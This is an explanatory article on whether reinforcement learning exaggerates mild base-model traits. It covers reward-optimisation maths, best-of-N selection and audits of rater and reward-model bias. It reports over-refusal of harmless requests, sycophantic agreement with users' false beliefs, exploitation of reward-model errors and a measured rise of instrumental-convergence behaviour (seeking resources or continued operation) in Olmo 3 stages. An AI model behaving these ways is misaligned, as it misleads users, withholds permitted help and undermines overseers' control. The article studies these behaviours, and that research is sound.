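# Does reinforcement learning exaggerate traits that were mild in the base model?

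## What it means for training to exaggerate a trait

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of web pages, books and code, which produces a base model. They then train it further to act as an assistant, a phase called post-training. This phase usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards the kinds of answer that scored well. Users often find the finished assistants long-winded, flattering, over-cautious and much alike. People usually blame reinforcement learning, on the theory that it exaggerates tendencies that were mild in the base model.

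*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares how a base model and an assistant built on it respond to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. The assistant, the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 405B, gives Bush's name and his dates in office in two sentences and stops. A smaller base model, Ministral-3-8B Base, behaves much like the large one in the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026). When told to list three causes of the First World War, it produces a page from a homework-help site, with user IDs and timestamps.

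In the Tülu example, the finished assistant writes less than the base model, whereas the usual complaint is that post-training makes models wordier. A word count on that one prompt would be poor evidence against the complaint, because the base model had no cue to stop.

The complaints are specific enough to measure. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert lists the signs that recurred in early chat models: stock openings such as "Certainly!", hedging, over-apologising, agreement with whatever the user seems to think, and refusals of harmless requests. He attributes the growing length of answers to raters, who on average prefer longer ones. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) examined sameness by collecting fifty answers from assistants to each of a hundred open-ended questions. They found that some answers to the same question read as paraphrases of one another.

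### How developers turn a base model into an assistant

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model learns to predict the assistant's words in example conversations, just as it earlier learned to predict web pages. A chat template, a fixed layout with markers for who is speaking, marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained on about 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3 on about a million. SFT uses no reward, but the model learns the style of its examples. Many of Tülu 3's examples came from other finished assistants, including GPT-4o, so a habit that reinforcement learning had strengthened in one model could pass to another through imitation.

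Developers then collect comparisons. A rater, who may be a person or another AI model, sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. From many such choices a reward model learns to score single answers, so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

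In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers to a set of prompts, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler measure of how far two probability distributions differ, reduces the reward as the model moves away from its starting distribution. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training pursues reward relative to that penalty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) writes this pressure as β, so a larger β means more pressure. Others, including Lambert, use β for the strength of the penalty, so a larger β means less pressure.

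Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective as RLHF without a separate reward model. It trains directly on stored pairs of answers, widening the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one. Both methods count as preference optimisation because the comparisons carry the raters' tastes into the model. They still need to be reported separately, because under RLHF the model learns from answers it has just written, while standard DPO doesn't require it to write any. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's fully open model family, the preferred answers came from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a very small one. Lambert also writes that DPO often has the side effect of lowering the probability of both answers, the rejected one more, and that the freed probability may go to behaviour that nobody compared.

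*Coopshift* (2026) studies how post-training changes cooperation between models by comparing a base, an SFT and an "Aligned" release in each of seven model families. In four of the seven, the "Aligned" release is a DPO model, so any trait that grows there does so under preference optimisation, which is not strictly reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is right or whether a program passes its tests. Because the score doesn't depend on a rater's taste, RLVR doesn't directly reward flattery, though it can reinforce any habit that tends to accompany correct answers. Tülu 3 was trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order, and much of the research on traits uses open models with this sequence because their developers released a copy of the model after each stage.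 According to Lambert, several 2026 models were instead built by running a shared round of SFT, training separate specialists with more SFT and extensive reinforcement learning, and then training one final model to learn from all of them. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten such specialists. Models built this way have no single pair of versions from before and after reinforcement learning to compare.

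### When a tendency counts as amplified

A trait is a tendency, measured as the rate or strength of a behaviour over a fixed set of prompts. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy, or flattering agreement, this way, using prompts in which the user signals a false belief. They score each answer from 0 to 1 for how strongly it endorses the belief, then average first over answers and then over prompts. With yes-or-no scores, a model that endorses the false belief in 30 of 100 answers has a sycophancy of 0.30.

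The prompts have to stay fixed because a change in prompts can look like a change in the model's character. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models that could reason in more than one style to match the style to the type of problem. The share of "forward" reasoning in their output then followed the share of problems that called for it. A training set with 90% of such problems produced about 90% forward reasoning, which would have looked like a strong new preference to anyone who saw only the output.

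The effect of training on a trait can be measured by comparing how often the trait appears on the same prompts before and after training. If flattery rises from 0% of answers to 20%, training has created it. If it rises from 10% to 40%, training has amplified a trait the starting model already showed. If it stays at 10%, training has left it unchanged, and if it falls from 10% to 2%, training has suppressed it. Creation can be hard to tell from amplification, because a sample of 100 answers with no flattery is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about 3%. Some traits that training seems to create are therefore probably amplified from a rate too low to show up in the sample.

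One training run can also do several of these things in turn. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used the same 76 tasks throughout Olmo 3's post-training to measure instrumental convergence, the pursuit of means that serve almost any goal, such as resources or continued operation. The behaviour appeared on 25% of tasks after SFT, 38% after DPO and 46% after 200 steps of RLVR, then fell to about 12% (nine tasks) in the finished model. Testing only the SFT model and the finished model would have shown suppression and missed the near-doubling in between. The rise between SFT and DPO was also a net change, as the behaviour appeared on 18 new tasks and disappeared from 8 old ones.

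### Tilting and sharpening

Even when training has clearly amplified a trait, the cause may still be unknown. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) separates two processes that discussions of reinforcement learning often treat as one. Tilting multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, so answers that earn more reward become more likely. Sharpening favors answers that were already likely under the starting model, by raising every probability to a power greater than one and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. It uses no information about what raters like or which answers are correct.

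Tilting and sharpening can affect the same trait differently. Suppose a model flatters in 10% of its answers, tilting multiplies the weight of every flattering answer by six, and sharpening squares every probability.

| Starting model | Flattery at the start | After tilting | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stock flattering answer at 10%; ninety plain answers at 1% each | 10% | 40% | 53% |
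| Ten flattering answers at 1% each; nine plain answers at 10% each | 10% | 40% | 1% |

Tilting gives the same result in both rows because it depends only on the reward. The effect of sharpening depends on how answers are worded. If flattery is always the same set phrase and plain answers are all worded differently, the set phrase is the most likely single answer, and sharpening raises it to more than half of all answers without any reward for flattery. If flattery takes many forms, sharpening nearly eliminates it. So the growth of a catchphrase is weak evidence that it was rewarded, while the growth of a diffuse habit, such as agreeing with the user, is stronger evidence of a reward or of imitation.

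Mittal and colleagues found that the likeliest responses tend to be short, so sharpening by itself should make answers shorter, and longer answers need another explanation. They also found sharpening unstable. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to maximise the likelihood of its responses under the starting model, its accuracy on a set of maths problems peaked at 63.5% and fell to 19.6% by the end of training. With a reward for correct answers, it finished at 66.9%.

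Either process, taken far enough, can end in mode collapse, where the model's answers concentrate on one or a few types and repeated sampling produces little variety. Mittal and colleagues note this risk for training that optimizes for reward with no KL penalty.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test measures the base model in a format comparable to the assistant's, because the format can greatly change the result. Fortier and colleagues asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to complete a metaphor about time. After a bare introductory phrase, its answers ranged from rubber bands to worms. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same phrase, 87% of the answers compared time to a river. A researcher would conclude that post-training destroyed the model's variety if they used the bare phrase, but that there had been little to destroy if they used the cheerful version. *I've Seen How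 This Goes* (2026) compares the stages of OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, by running the base model on raw text and every later stage through its chat template, so the difference between the base model and the next stage reflects both the training and the change in format.

However, no format is neutral. The cheerful opening prompts the base model to imitate an assistant, and recent base models may have been trained on a good deal of assistant text. Fortier and colleagues suspect this of Qwen3, which converged with less prompting than the others. It is therefore sensible to measure a base model in several formats and report the spread. Sampling settings need the same care. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used the same level of randomness for 13 versions of Olmo 3, although the model's developers recommend a higher level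 for the base model.

Each training stage also needs to be measured separately. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports how often OLMo 2 7B failed to recall something from earlier in its input. The base model failed 194 times in 400, the SFT model 58 times, the DPO model 49 and the final RLVR model 48. RLVR removed only one of the 146 failures eliminated during training, but a comparison of just the base and final models could lead a reader to credit reinforcement learning with all of them. Loss of variety can be misattributed in the same way, since much of it may occur at SFT.

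Even measuring a trait at each stage of training reveals little about why it changed unless the reward is known. *Decodable In-Context State* calls its comparisons observational because successive public releases differ in their data as well as their training method. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that Tülu 3 had learned at SFT and found that some grew and some shrank in later training. It found no simple rule to predict which, and suggests that the comparison data for DPO may explain the difference. It did not have the reward gap, which is the average reward of answers that show a trait minus the average reward of answers that do not. If a trait grows during RLHF and its reward gap is positive, the reward provides a mechanism for the growth. If the gap is zero or negative, something else probably explains it.

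Some researchers avoid the problem by training the models themselves. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) built 297 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that differed in the order of their training stages and the mixture of Republican and Democratic views in their data. Some versions with very different mixtures in a final round of reinforcement learning ended with the same overall leaning, so nobody could have predicted the outcome from the last stage's data. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) ran SFT and RLVR from the same three base models, five times each. Where one method produced the better model, the researchers also compared versions with closely matched scores, so that they would not mistake a difference in skill for an effect of the method.

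The usual comparison between a base model and a finished assistant does not meet these requirements, so it cannot show that reinforcement learning exaggerated a trait. It combines the effects of SFT, DPO, RLHF and RLVR, usually with a change of format, and leaves the reward unknown. For a commercial product, it also includes the effects of deployment. In 2023 Llama 2 Chat refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program, and many people blamed too much RLHF. Lambert argues in *Over Optimization* that such refusals partly reflected the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and that the developers' data guidelines had set the balance between caution and usefulness. This defends the algorithm well but the RLHF stage less well, because a reward model is one of the main ways such guidelines influence a model's behaviour.

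Five kinds of evidence help assess whether reinforcement learning exaggerates traits. Mathematical analysis can show which way a given reward must push a trait if optimisation works as intended, but not what real rewards favour. Audits of raters and reward models measure that directly. Controlled training experiments come closest to proving cause because they change one ingredient and hold the rest fixed, though most use models far smaller than commercial ones. Comparisons of successive training stages cover realistic training recipes and can show when a trait grew, but not why. Incidents in deployed systems show that a trait can grow enough for ordinary users to notice, but outsiders depend largely on the developer's own account of the cause.

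## What the mathematics of reward optimisation predicts

The standard RLHF objective has an exact solution, so for a given reward we can calculate how common a trait would become if training worked perfectly, and then compare that with the result of real training.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

On a single prompt, training tries to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

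The starting model is whichever model enters reinforcement learning, usually the SFT model, though many papers call it the base or reference model. The KL term averages, over the trained model's answers, the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. The best possible distribution of answers is

optimal probability = starting probability × exp(β × reward) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

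Shapira and colleagues give a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging the formula expresses the reward as (1/β) × [log(optimal probability / starting probability) + log Z]. Putting that expression into the objective cancels the starting probabilities and leaves, for any candidate model,

objective = (1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(candidate ‖ optimum).

The first term is the same for every candidate. The second term subtracts a quantity that is zero when the candidate is the optimum and positive otherwise, so every other distribution scores lower.

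The formula is easiest to use in the form of odds. Dividing the expression for one answer by the expression for another removes Z:

new odds = starting odds × exp(β × difference in reward).

Suppose flattering answers to some prompt always earn 1 point more than plain ones. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of flattery by e, about 2.7. If the model starts out flattering in 10% of its answers, the odds are 1 to 9. At β = 3 the multiplier is about 20, so the odds become about 20 to 9 and the model flatters in about 69% of its answers.

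| Flattery at the start | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 13% |
| 10% | 23% | 69% | 94% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

With a one-point lead, raters pick the flattering answer 73% of the time, which is a modest preference. At β = 5, a model that began by flattering in 10% of its answers ends up flattering in 94% of them, well above the raters' 73%. This exaggeration is the correct solution to the problem the developers set, not a malfunction.

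The rarest trait grows by the largest factor, about 130-fold at β = 5, but reaches only 13%. Under this formula, training cannot create a new trait, because a starting probability of zero stays zero whatever the reward. Growth from a very low rate is easy to mistake for the creation of a new trait.

### Which way a trait moves

Real rewards vary among flattering answers and among plain ones. Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule for the optimum, which holds for any measurable trait and any strength of pressure:

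change in the trait = covariance(trait, exp(β × reward)) / Z.

The covariance is calculated over the starting model's answers. It is positive when answers that show the trait tend to have higher weights. The reward needn't depend on the trait directly. If flattering answers tend to be longer and the reward favours length, flattery will increase.

For a yes-or-no trait that appears in a share p of the starting model's answers, the rule becomes

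change = p(1 − p) × (W₁ − W₀) / Z,

where W₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among answers with the trait and W₀ is the same average among the rest. In the earlier example, with p = 10% and β = 3, this gives 0.09 × 19.1 / 2.91, or 59 percentage points, which takes flattery from 10% to 69%.

The factor p(1 − p) measures how evenly the starting model's answers are split between showing the trait and not showing it. It peaks at 0.25 when half the answers show the trait and approaches zero when almost all or almost none do. Shapira and colleagues infer that amplification effectively disappears when a model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes. This is right under weak pressure but less reliable under strong pressure. A model that endorses a false belief once in a thousand answers is confident by any ordinary standard, but at β = 5 it endorses the belief in about one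 answer in eight (top row of the table).

When β is small, the exponential is nearly a straight line and the rule simplifies again:

change ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap.

With a one-point reward gap, a 10% starting rate and β = 0.1, flattery rises by about 0.9 percentage points. On a single prompt under weak pressure, the sign of the reward gap determines whether flattery rises or falls. Over a set of prompts, each gap is weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the starting rate on that prompt, so a large gap on a question the model never gets wrong matters less than a small gap on one it sometimes gets wrong.

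Under strong pressure, the average reward can wrongly predict which trait will grow, because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few top-scoring answers. Consider a case where every flattering answer earns 1 point and plain answers earn 0, except for one in a hundred that is outstanding and earns 5. Flattery's average reward is then 0.95 points higher. From a starting rate of 10%, flattery rises to 14% at β = 0.5, but falls to 11% at β = 1 and 0.4% at β = 2 as the outstanding plain answers come to dominate. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen. The opposite is just as possible, with a few very high-scoring flattering answers outweighing a reward that usually favours correction. Two training runs that differ only in pressure can therefore push the same trait in opposite directions.

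### Selection without training

Reinforcement learning isn't the only way to apply pressure. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers, a reward model scores them and the user sees only the winner. The model's weights never change, yet Shapira and colleagues find the same kind of rule:

change in the trait = N × covariance(trait, U^(N−1)).

Here U is an answer's rank, meaning the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. The rule describes the selection process exactly, so it holds whether or not training has reached an ideal end point.

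Best-of-N selection depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers. If every flattering answer outscores every plain one, a model that flatters in 10% of its answers will show flattery in 34% of selected answers at N = 4 and 81% at N = 16, whether the gap in score is a hundredth of a point or ten points. A tiny but consistent bias in a reward model can therefore do more damage under best-of-N than under training with a KL penalty, where the effect depends on the size of the bias. Researchers can also use best-of-N to test a reward model under increasing optimisation pressure by raising N, without training anything.

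### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Optimisation amplifies a reward gap but doesn't create one, so in RLHF the gap has to come from the raters' comparisons. The only comparisons that matter are those between an answer that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over pairs. This average equals the reward gap if the reward model can represent the raters' choices exactly and has unlimited training data.

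An audit that measures only how often raters preferred agreement can get the direction of training wrong. Suppose that 95% of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons, while the other 5% are so absurd that they win only one in ten thousand. Agreement wins 57% of comparisons overall. But the absurd answers have log-odds of about −9, which pulls the average log-odds just below zero, so the reward slightly favours correction.

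A reward model that cannot represent the raters' choices adds another source of error. Shapira and colleagues build a four-answer example in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting rewards favour correction by 0.07. They also prove that if the raters' bias is large relative to the model's average error on these pairs, the reward gap has the same sign as the bias.

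Balancing the data across political or factual positions doesn't remove the problem. If raters reward agreement with whatever the user believes, the bias can be positive both for prompts that defend a claim and for prompts that attack it, and the reward model learns to favour agreement itself. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might do this because agreement feels supportive, and because they sometimes share the user's mistake. Based on the second reason, they conjecture, but haven't tested, that flattery will grow more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens when users rate their own conversations.

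RLVR involves no raters, so if flattering answers score higher, the same analysis implies that the developers have specified the check badly.

### Measuring the gap in open reward models

To find out how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. In other prompts, the model answers first and the user then asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with open reward models ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

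Agreement received a higher average reward than correction on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar across reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Correction scored higher on most prompts, so these rewards don't push uniformly towards flattery. Their overall effect depends on how large the reward differences are and how evenly the starting model splits between agreeing and correcting on the prompts where they occur.

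The two instructions may have produced answers that differ in tone as well as agreement, with the supportive ones sounding warmer or more assertive. The researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured gap may be a reward for style. The 64 supportive answers also come from a model instructed to flatter, whereas the theory is about flattery that a starting model produces unprompted.

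The researchers then tested whether the sign of the gap predicted the direction of change in flattery. They sorted prompts by that sign and applied best-of-N selection to a different model, a Llama 3 model after SFT. As N increased, flattery rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. Some agreement was likely because the same reward model both measured the gap and selected the answers. However, the gap was measured on one model's staged answers and still predicted the direction of change in another model's ordinary answers. A version of the Llama model trained with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, was also more flattering than the SFT version, but that comparison covers only one pair of models.

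The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops flattery from growing is (1/β) × log(W₁/W₀), or zero if that number is negative. If flattering answers always earn one extra point, the penalty is one point. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that are no more flattering than the starting model, this penalty gives the one closest to the model that ordinary RLHF would produce. They didn't train a model with it, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced flattery under best-of-N. Detecting agreement is hard, because a model trained against a detector may learn to endorse the user's view in ways that the detector misses. Even a perfect penalty only stops flattery from growing during reinforcement learning,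 so whatever flattery the model picked up during SFT remains.

### When raters disagree

With flattery, the problem is the raters' bias, but RLHF can also distort a preference that nobody objects to. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a population that prefers apples to oranges by 70 to 30 and a language model that prefers them by 90 to 10. If RLHF starts from that model, with a perfect reward model and a KL weight of one (β = 1), the optimum multiplies the two sets of odds, 7/3 × 9 = 21. The trained model chooses apples 21 times for every orange, a stronger preference than either the population or the starting model had.

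Adjusting the pressure, β, doesn't help. At β = 0 the odds are already 9 to 1 for apples, and any reward for apples pushes them further from the population's 7 to 3. If the starting model had instead favoured oranges 90 to 10, it would choose apples only 21% of the time at β = 1, and matching the population would require a β of about 3.6. The right β depends on the starting model's preference, which varies by prompt, but developers normally choose one β for the whole run. With no penalty, the model always chooses the preferred option, even if the preference is only 51 to 49.

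Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form preference collapse, in which minority preferences virtually vanish. They show that it can persist under other common measures of distance between distributions. They argue that early stopping, which ends training before the optimum, reduces the distortion but cannot remove it, because the optimum itself is distorted. Reproducing a 70 to 30 split is a sensible goal when the question is a matter of taste, such as which fruit to choose, but not when it has a correct answer, as in arithmetic.

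Their evidence from real models is harder to interpret. They sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the starting model usually gave one answer a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length explains much of this. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. Two exact wordings can differ enormously in probability even if the model often produces answers expressing both opinions, so the measurement reflects wording more than opinion.

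Xiao and colleagues also tried replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across answers. In theory this reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, but it made OPT-1.3B produce near-gibberish, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) above 2,300, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. A compromise kept the ordinary penalty for text to which the starting model assigned low probability. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by about 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. Developers therefore cannot simply drop the KL penalty, because it keeps the text readable even though it also carries the starting model's biases into the trained model.

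### Equal and unequal rewards

The pressures in these examples are low compared with common practice. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports that a KL weight of 0.001 is common, which corresponds to β = 1,000. At that setting, if two answers start out equally likely and differ by 0.1 in reward, the optimum makes the higher-reward one e^100 times as likely as the other, a factor of more than 10^43. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under a KL penalty every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but in this example the lower-reward answer's probability is so small that a user would never see it.

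When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor in their probability ratio is 1, so the ratio is the same at the optimum as before training. If one correct solution was 15 times as likely as another, it stays 15 times as likely, whatever the KL weight. Equal rewards are normal in RLVR, where every correct answer typically earns 1 point. Weakening the KL penalty to encourage exploration makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't make rare correct answers more likely relative to common ones. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the result as collapse by design, but when rewards are equal, the optimum neither strengthens the base model's preference among correct answers nor restores variety.

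When answers differ in both reward and starting probability, the amount of pressure determines which one the model comes to prefer. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a familiar answer earned a reward of 0.75, and a better one earned 1.0 but was about seven times less likely at the start. Their formula predicts that the model should switch to the better answer when the KL weight falls below 0.132, or β rises above about 7.6. In the simulation, the switch happened between weights of 0.15 and 0.10. More pressure can therefore make a model less conventional if the unusual answer earns more. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same arithmetic to design a remedy, which raises the reward of good but unfamiliar answers by just enough to cancel their disadvantage. They report more varied outputs from language models and from models that generate molecules, with no loss of quality.

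### How equally good answers diverge

RLVR usually changes the mix of correct solutions, even though the mix should stay the same if equal rewards preserve the starting ratios. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) uses problems with several distinct correct answers, such as different ways to colour a network so that no two neighbours match. A program checks whether each answer is correct and which kind of solution it is. The researchers measured variety as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem were of different kinds, which separates it from accuracy. In Qwen2.5-3B, variety fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across five types of problem and three training methods. The model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with one of the methods.

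The likely cause is the route that training takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training that maximises average reward with no KL penalty. Any mix of correct answers then earns a perfect score, so the objective doesn't choose between them, and the outcome depends on how the model got there. In an idealised version of training with small, continuous steps, they find that

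growth rate of log(p_A / p_B) = p_A × advantage of A − p_B × advantage of B.

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a model gives correct answer A 20% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Its average reward is 0.3, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.7. But the model produces A twice as often, so training pushes A up twice as strongly (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, against 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for B). The ratio of A to B rises above its initial value of 2, and as A becomes more common, the push towards it grows. At the KL-penalised optimum, the ratio would still be 2.

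Sinha and colleagues call the eventual collapse unavoidable, even among answers with equal rewards. But in their equation, the drift requires some answers to earn less than others, because if all rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. As the model improves and wrong answers disappear, the advantages of the correct ones shrink towards zero and the drift slows. The equation gives the direction of drift, but a training run of ordinary length may stop well short of collapse.

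Sampling makes this worse, because a model in training learns only from the answers it happens to write. With 16 attempts at a problem, as in d'Aliberti and colleagues' experiments, a type of solution with a 1% probability turns up in about 15% of batches, and one with a 0.1% probability in fewer than 2%. The rarer a solution becomes, the less often training reinforces it, so a loss is hard to reverse. To test this explanation, d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution as the model found it, then trained on all the stored solutions equally, leaving the reward unchanged. Both accuracy and variety improved at three model sizes, which is good evidence that sampling, not the reward, was causing the loss of solutions.

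Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by how often that answer appears, which cancels the advantage common answers have. On a small grid with four equally good regions, the standard method ended up in one region, while the corrected method covered all four and came about nine times closer to the intended distribution. On a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was much smaller, about 30%.

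If two ways of opening a correct answer earn the same reward, the more common one can still take over during training. A zero reward gap therefore rules out tilting as the explanation for a trait's growth, but reinforcement learning could still have caused it.

### Sharpening

When the answer that is already ahead becomes more likely, the effect looks much like sharpening, which means raising each probability to a power and rescaling so they sum to 1. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Raising these to the fourth power gives 0.1296, 0.0081 and 0.0001, which rescale to about 94%, 6% and 0.1%. The leading answer goes from twice as likely as the second to sixteen times as likely.

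Sharpening is also a special case of tilting. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) points out that the optimal-policy formula produces sharpening when the reward is the logarithm of an answer's starting probability. With that reward, β = 3 gives the fourth power of the starting probability. Any reward that favours likely-sounding text will therefore cause some sharpening along with its other effects.

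*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) shows that sharpening differs from lowering the temperature, a setting that makes a model stick more closely to its likeliest next word. Suppose a model has one answer beginning with "Yes" at 40% and three beginning with "No" at 20% each. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers makes "Yes" the favourite, at 57%. Squaring the probabilities of the first word makes "No" the favourite, at 69%, because the probabilities of the three "No" answers are added together before being squared. A low-temperature sample from the starting model is therefore a poor guide to how sharpening would change a trait.

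Karan and Du used repeated resampling to approximate the fourth-power distribution of several models, without any training or reward. The results were close to those of GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, on a set of competition maths problems, and better on programming problems. If sharpening alone can do this, some of what developers credit to reward may come from strengthening preferences the starting model already had. That would fit reports that rewards barely related to correctness can still raise maths scores.

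Talwar and colleagues give reasons to doubt the mathematical explanation, but not the scores. They found that existing methods don't reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. Karan and Du's method gets stuck on a few high-probability answers. In a related method that keeps 64 partial answers in play, the number with substantial weight fell to about eight within 64 tokens, the short pieces of text that models write one at a time. A simpler method, which keeps the most likely partial answers at intervals, reproduced most of the gains. When Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution much more closely, the improvements were inconsistent and depended on the model and task. So favouring likely answers can help with reasoning, but there is less reason to trust the exact power formula as a description of what reinforcement learning does.

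### Where the idealisation fails

The optimal-policy formula defines a separate ideal distribution for each prompt. But a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one also affects its responses to others. If the reward favours flattery on questions of taste, the model may also flatter on questions of fact, where the reward favours correction. A calculation for either kind of prompt alone would not predict this.

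For rare traits, however, finite sampling can limit amplification. In the table above, flattery grows from 0.1% to 13% at β = 5, but training can only reinforce flattery that appears in the sampled answers. With 16 answers per prompt, it appears in fewer than 2% of batches. A run may end before the trait becomes common, or may amplify it considerably if it happens to appear early. Two runs with identical rewards can therefore finish with different rates of a trait, although the formula predicts only one rate.

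Reward models are also least reliable at the high scores that most affect the formula's result. They learn from a limited number of comparisons, and strong optimisation favours the answers they score highest, including those scored highly by mistake. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives 10 points to one flattering answer in a thousand and 0 to all other answers, flattering or not. Flattering answers then score only 0.01 points more on average than the rest. At β = 1, optimisation still raises the rate of flattery from 10% to 72%, and nearly all of that flattery is the overrated answer.

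GX-Chen and colleagues note that some algorithms, including GRPO, may in effect use a different penalty from the one in the formula, measuring the KL distance from the starting model to the trained one instead of the reverse. The optimal probability of an answer is then proportional to its starting probability divided by (Λ − reward), where Λ is a constant slightly or greatly above the highest reward, depending on the pressure. Answers with equal rewards still keep their starting ratio, but a difference in reward no longer has an exponential effect.

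Most runs also stop early, either after a fixed number of steps or when test scores begin to fall. If training moves steadily towards the optimum, the trait will change in the predicted direction but by less than the full amount. Training may not move steadily, because the first updates change the most common answers most, regardless of how common those answers are at the optimum. The predicted size of a change is therefore much less reliable than its direction. Under strong optimisation pressure, even the direction depends on rare, high-scoring answers that a small audit could easily miss.

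## What raters and reward models favour

If a trait grows because training tilts the model towards reward, the reward must favour that trait, and researchers can check whether it does without training anything. In a paired-answer audit, they write two versions of the same answer that differ in one feature, then score both with the reward model. This isolates the effect of that feature, which is hard to do by comparing the scores of ordinary answers. Long answers, for example, often contain more information than short ones, so a high average score for long answers could reflect either the information or the length. If people judge the same pairs, the audit also shows whether the reward model favours the same versions they do.

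### One answer, written two ways

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues audited five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had GPT-4o answer a question and then rewrite the answer with more of one feature, for example by turning a sentence on the benefits of exercise into a numbered list. Rewriting can also polish the prose or drop a detail, which would distort a comparison with the original. So they had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites.

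Each feature had 100 questions. Those for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were about language-technology research. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human choice. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the task required expertise. Four open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the same pairs.

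The audit reports skew, the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature gets the higher score. It also reports miscalibration, the share in which the reward model and the human majority disagree.

Reward models scored the response with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, and miscalibration was only about 15%. If training against these rewards produced more lists, the increase would reflect human taste. Reward models scored the longer response higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in only 33.7%. They scored the vaguer response higher in about 61% of pairs, well above the human rate, and miscalibration exceeded 50%.

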